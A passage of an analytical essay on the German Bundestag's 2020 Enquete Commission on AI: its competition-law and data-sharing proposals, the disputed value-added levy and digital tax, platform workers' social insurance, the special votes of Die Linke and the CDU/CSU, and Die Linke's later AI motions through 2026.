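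The economy group wanted competition law to give firms more practical control over their own data and more legal certainty when they cooperate, and to make platforms that dominate a market follow clear rules of conduct (p. 121). Such a rule might forbid a marketplace from ranking its own goods above those of other sellers. An authority could then act faster, because it would not have to spend several years proving from scratch that the practice was an abuse.

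The group discussed data trustees, neutral bodies that hold data for several parties and grant access on agreed terms, but did not firmly recommend them. It also discussed making companies share data as a condition of public contracts if they provide essential services or have privileged access to data. A bus operator working for a city, for instance, might have to publish its passenger numbers.

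The summary recommends voluntary data sharing through trust centres and data cooperatives for small and medium-sized firms, in the expectation that this will curb the concentration that favours "GAFAM" (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft). That seems optimistic. Pooling data may help small firms catch up, but it takes nothing away from the large ones and does not stop them from using their position unfairly. Of these remedies, only the conduct rules would directly restrain a dominant platform.

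Parliament adopted such rules less than three months after the report came out, in an amendment to German competition law that took effect on 19 January 2021. Section 19a lets the Federal Cartel Office, the competition authority, designate a company as having paramount significance across markets, partly on the basis of its access to data. The office can then prohibit the company from certain practices, such as favouring its own services. The amendment also lets firms that plan to cooperate get the office's assessment in advance. By September 2024 the office had designated all five companies in the acronym: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta (formerly Facebook), Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

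The commission can claim little credit for this, because the government had approved its bill on 9 September 2020, seven weeks before the report appeared. A more likely common source is the Commission on Competition Law 4.0, a government panel that made extensive recommendations in September 2019. The economy group cited them in its own proposals.

### Public money and private gains

Members also disagreed about what the state should fund. The unnamed minority in the economy group wanted to limit support to AI that serves the common good. The main text of the group's 2019 summary, published by the Bundestag, instead called for shared data, ambitious "moonshot" projects and spaces to test ideas quickly.

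The minority had wanted to make social benefit a condition for funding AI applications. The majority text of the final report comes quite close to this view, but makes social benefit a priority instead. On page 126, the economy group called for strategic support for uses of AI that promise social benefits or could create value sustainably, so a commercially promising application with no particular social purpose could still receive money. But the group also saw the current search for uses of AI as a chance to set a course for society, and it wanted to promote applications that limit new monopolies and serve social and ecological aims.

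The umbrella part's economic reason for this kind of funding is that some applications could benefit society but struggle to find a market. Public money can support a new technology until it pays for itself, and the majority noted that it had often done so for major innovations. The majority saw the most pressing public interest in fighting climate change and in social justice, especially in giving people a share of the digital economy's returns.

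Funding can influence which systems firms develop, but it does not distribute the profits. A levy on value added, which members disputed (p. 310), would distribute them more directly. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. Germany finances its social insurance largely through contributions on wages, so a firm that replaces employees with software pays less into it even if it produces as much as before.

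If employers contribute 20 per cent of wages, a firm with €10 million in value added and a wage bill of €6 million pays €1.2 million. If automation cuts the wage bill to €4 million and value added stays the same, the payment falls to €0.8 million. A levy of 12 per cent on value added would bring in €1.2 million in both cases.

Such a levy would protect the insurance system against a falling share of wages and relieve employers such as care homes, which spend most of their income on staff. The main objection is that the levy would make investment in machines and software less attractive. This objection carried some weight in the commission, which was also worried that German firms were slow to turn AI pilots into large projects.

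Members also considered a digital tax to preserve media diversity, a narrower purpose than financing social insurance. In its chapter on people and society, the German Bundestag's summary describes the tax as useful for this purpose, alongside competition law. It would apply to the AI-based services that give platforms and social media companies a disproportionate share of the advertising market. The argument concerns the survival of newspapers and broadcasters, which compete for the same advertising.

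The CDU/CSU submitted a special vote against this chapter and against the media group's recommendations on media markets. The footnote announcing it does not include the reason, but the combination of chapters suggests that the CDU/CSU objected to the digital tax. If so, the largest parliamentary group lost this argument, and its coalition partner, the SPD, probably sided with members of the opposition.

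The union ver.di had demanded that AI's profits benefit everyone and suggested spending part of them on training and preventive health care. Lothar Schröder considered the demand met. The majority shared the aim, but its members could not agree on a levy to achieve it, and the digital tax had a different purpose.

### Platform workers and social insurance

The problem of wage-based contributions is most obvious in platform work. A courier who takes orders through an app may count as self-employed. The platform then pays no employer's contribution, and the courier may have no pension or unemployment cover unless it is arranged privately. Ver.di wanted platform operators to pay into the system.

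On page 319, the majority recommended only examining whether, and to what extent, lawmakers could develop suitable criteria for bringing platform workers in need of protection under social insurance. Even if they could, the criteria would not necessarily cover everyone who works through a platform. The majority left the wider future of social security to an expert commission, which it wanted parliament to set up after the 2021 election.

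The work group had a general reason for such restraint. In its provisional results of September 2020, published by the Bundestag, it argued that AI changes too quickly and has too many uses for lawmakers to regulate it in detail, so they should set the framework and enable other rule-makers to work out the rest. This approach is sensible for learning software in a factory with a strong works council, but less convincing for couriers, who often have nobody to bargain for them and who need a pension however the app changes.

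The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 later went further on employment status. Member states must presume that a platform worker is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. A platform that disagrees has to prove that the person is self-employed. Germany abstained when EU labour ministers approved the text in March 2024, but it still had to write the rules into national law.

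The presumption does not automatically apply to social security proceedings, but member states may extend it to them. A courier could therefore use it to claim paid holiday from a platform and still face a separate dispute about pension contributions. The directive left the commission's question about social insurance largely to German lawmakers.

### The special vote signed by Butollo

Butollo, an expert member of the commission, signed at least one special vote, a dissent by Die Linke on the chapter "Business and Work", with the MPs Petra Sitte and Jessica Tatti. The German Bundestag lists the dissent in a footnote on page 10 of its English summary, but the footnote does not give the signatories' demand or reasons.

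The chapter combines very different proposals. It describes start-ups as a major driving force and recommends more funding and public contracts for them. It also calls for an "update" of co-determination, a requirement that people decide personnel matters, and an examination of platform workers' insurance. Die Linke might have objected to its generous treatment of business, its caution on social insurance, or something it leaves out. Butollo's signature does not show that he opposed any particular recommendation.

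The CDU/CSU's two dissents in the summary are each directed at a chapter of the summary and at the chapter of the full report on which it draws. Die Linke's vote is directed only at the summary chapter, which contains a selection of the commission's recommendations in shortened form. Its three signatories may therefore have objected to what the summary selected or emphasised, rather than to everything the project groups had written.

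Experts do not seem to have signed their parliamentary group's dissents automatically. Six CDU/CSU experts signed the vote on the data chapter. Four of them also signed the vote on the chapter containing the digital tax, but Alexander Filipović and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow did not. Katharina Zweig, Die Linke's other expert, did not sign the vote on business and work, though she may have left the subject to Butollo, since she belonged to the groups on the state and the media. Still, these missing signatures make it more likely that Butollo signed because he agreed with the vote than because his seat required it.

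Members also disagreed about whether to sort AI systems into risk classes in advance, as the Data Ethics Commission had recommended and the EU's AI Act later did. The majority warned against treating all AI with suspicion and wanted to limit requirements to high-risk uses.

The public statements about the report were friendlier than the special votes. Andreas Steier, a CDU MP who signed both CDU/CSU dissents, said his group aimed to balance opportunity and safety. The SPD's Bundestag group stressed that good working conditions must remain secure in the age of AI. The president of the industry association Bitkom (2020) called the report a mammoth work and a lasting reference.

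The industry association Bitkom welcomed the commission's broad survey of AI, which it considered decisive for the future, but one of its executives, Susanne Dehmel, opposed parts of the survey. Dehmel, who sat on the September 2020 panel with Butollo, signed both CDU/CSU dissents.

### Die Linke's positions since 2020

Die Linke continued to argue for stricter rules after the commission ended. Sitte was among the MPs who put forward a motion on the draft AI Act calling for sustainable and socially just regulation. The committee's report on the motion, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), appeared on 14 November that year.

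The party has since put taxation at the centre of its case against the large platforms. Die Linke im Bundestag's *Digitalkonzerne endlich besteuern!*, a position paper of 11 November 2025, attributes their market power to business models based on data, aggressive tax avoidance and a global system that favours concentration. The commission's majority had made the first point, but its main remedies were conduct rules and better access to data. If tax avoidance also helps a company to grow, those remedies leave part of its advantage untouched. The paper also objects to the political influence of the billionaires who own such companies, and data sharing would hardly reduce that influence.

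In July 2026, the party also asked the government about the working conditions and mental health of data workers, who create, label, check and correct the material on which AI systems depend (Zerr, Meiser and colleagues, *Arbeitsbedingungen und psychischer Gesundheitsschutz von Datenarbeiterinnen und Datenarbeitern*, 2026). The question presents data as the product of somebody's labour, rather than mainly as something companies own, as in the commission's account of data-rich firms.

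In a Bundestag motion of March 2026 on the government's own use of AI, Die Linke argued that AI systems worsen existing inequality. It referred to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The party also raised the problem that officials may be unable to trace how a system reached its result. A government commission on the welfare state had recently proposed using such systems in discretionary decisions, where the law leaves officials a choice.

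The party could have cited the majority text of 2020 on this point. According to the passages that Schröder and Röspel reprinted, courts must be able to examine the main reasons for an official's discretionary decision. The majority concluded that authorities could not use an AI system for such decisions while its reasoning remained a black box to outsiders.

The committee on digital affairs gave its recommendation on the motion in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), dated 10 June. Die Linke was in opposition, so the motion needed votes from the governing parties to pass.
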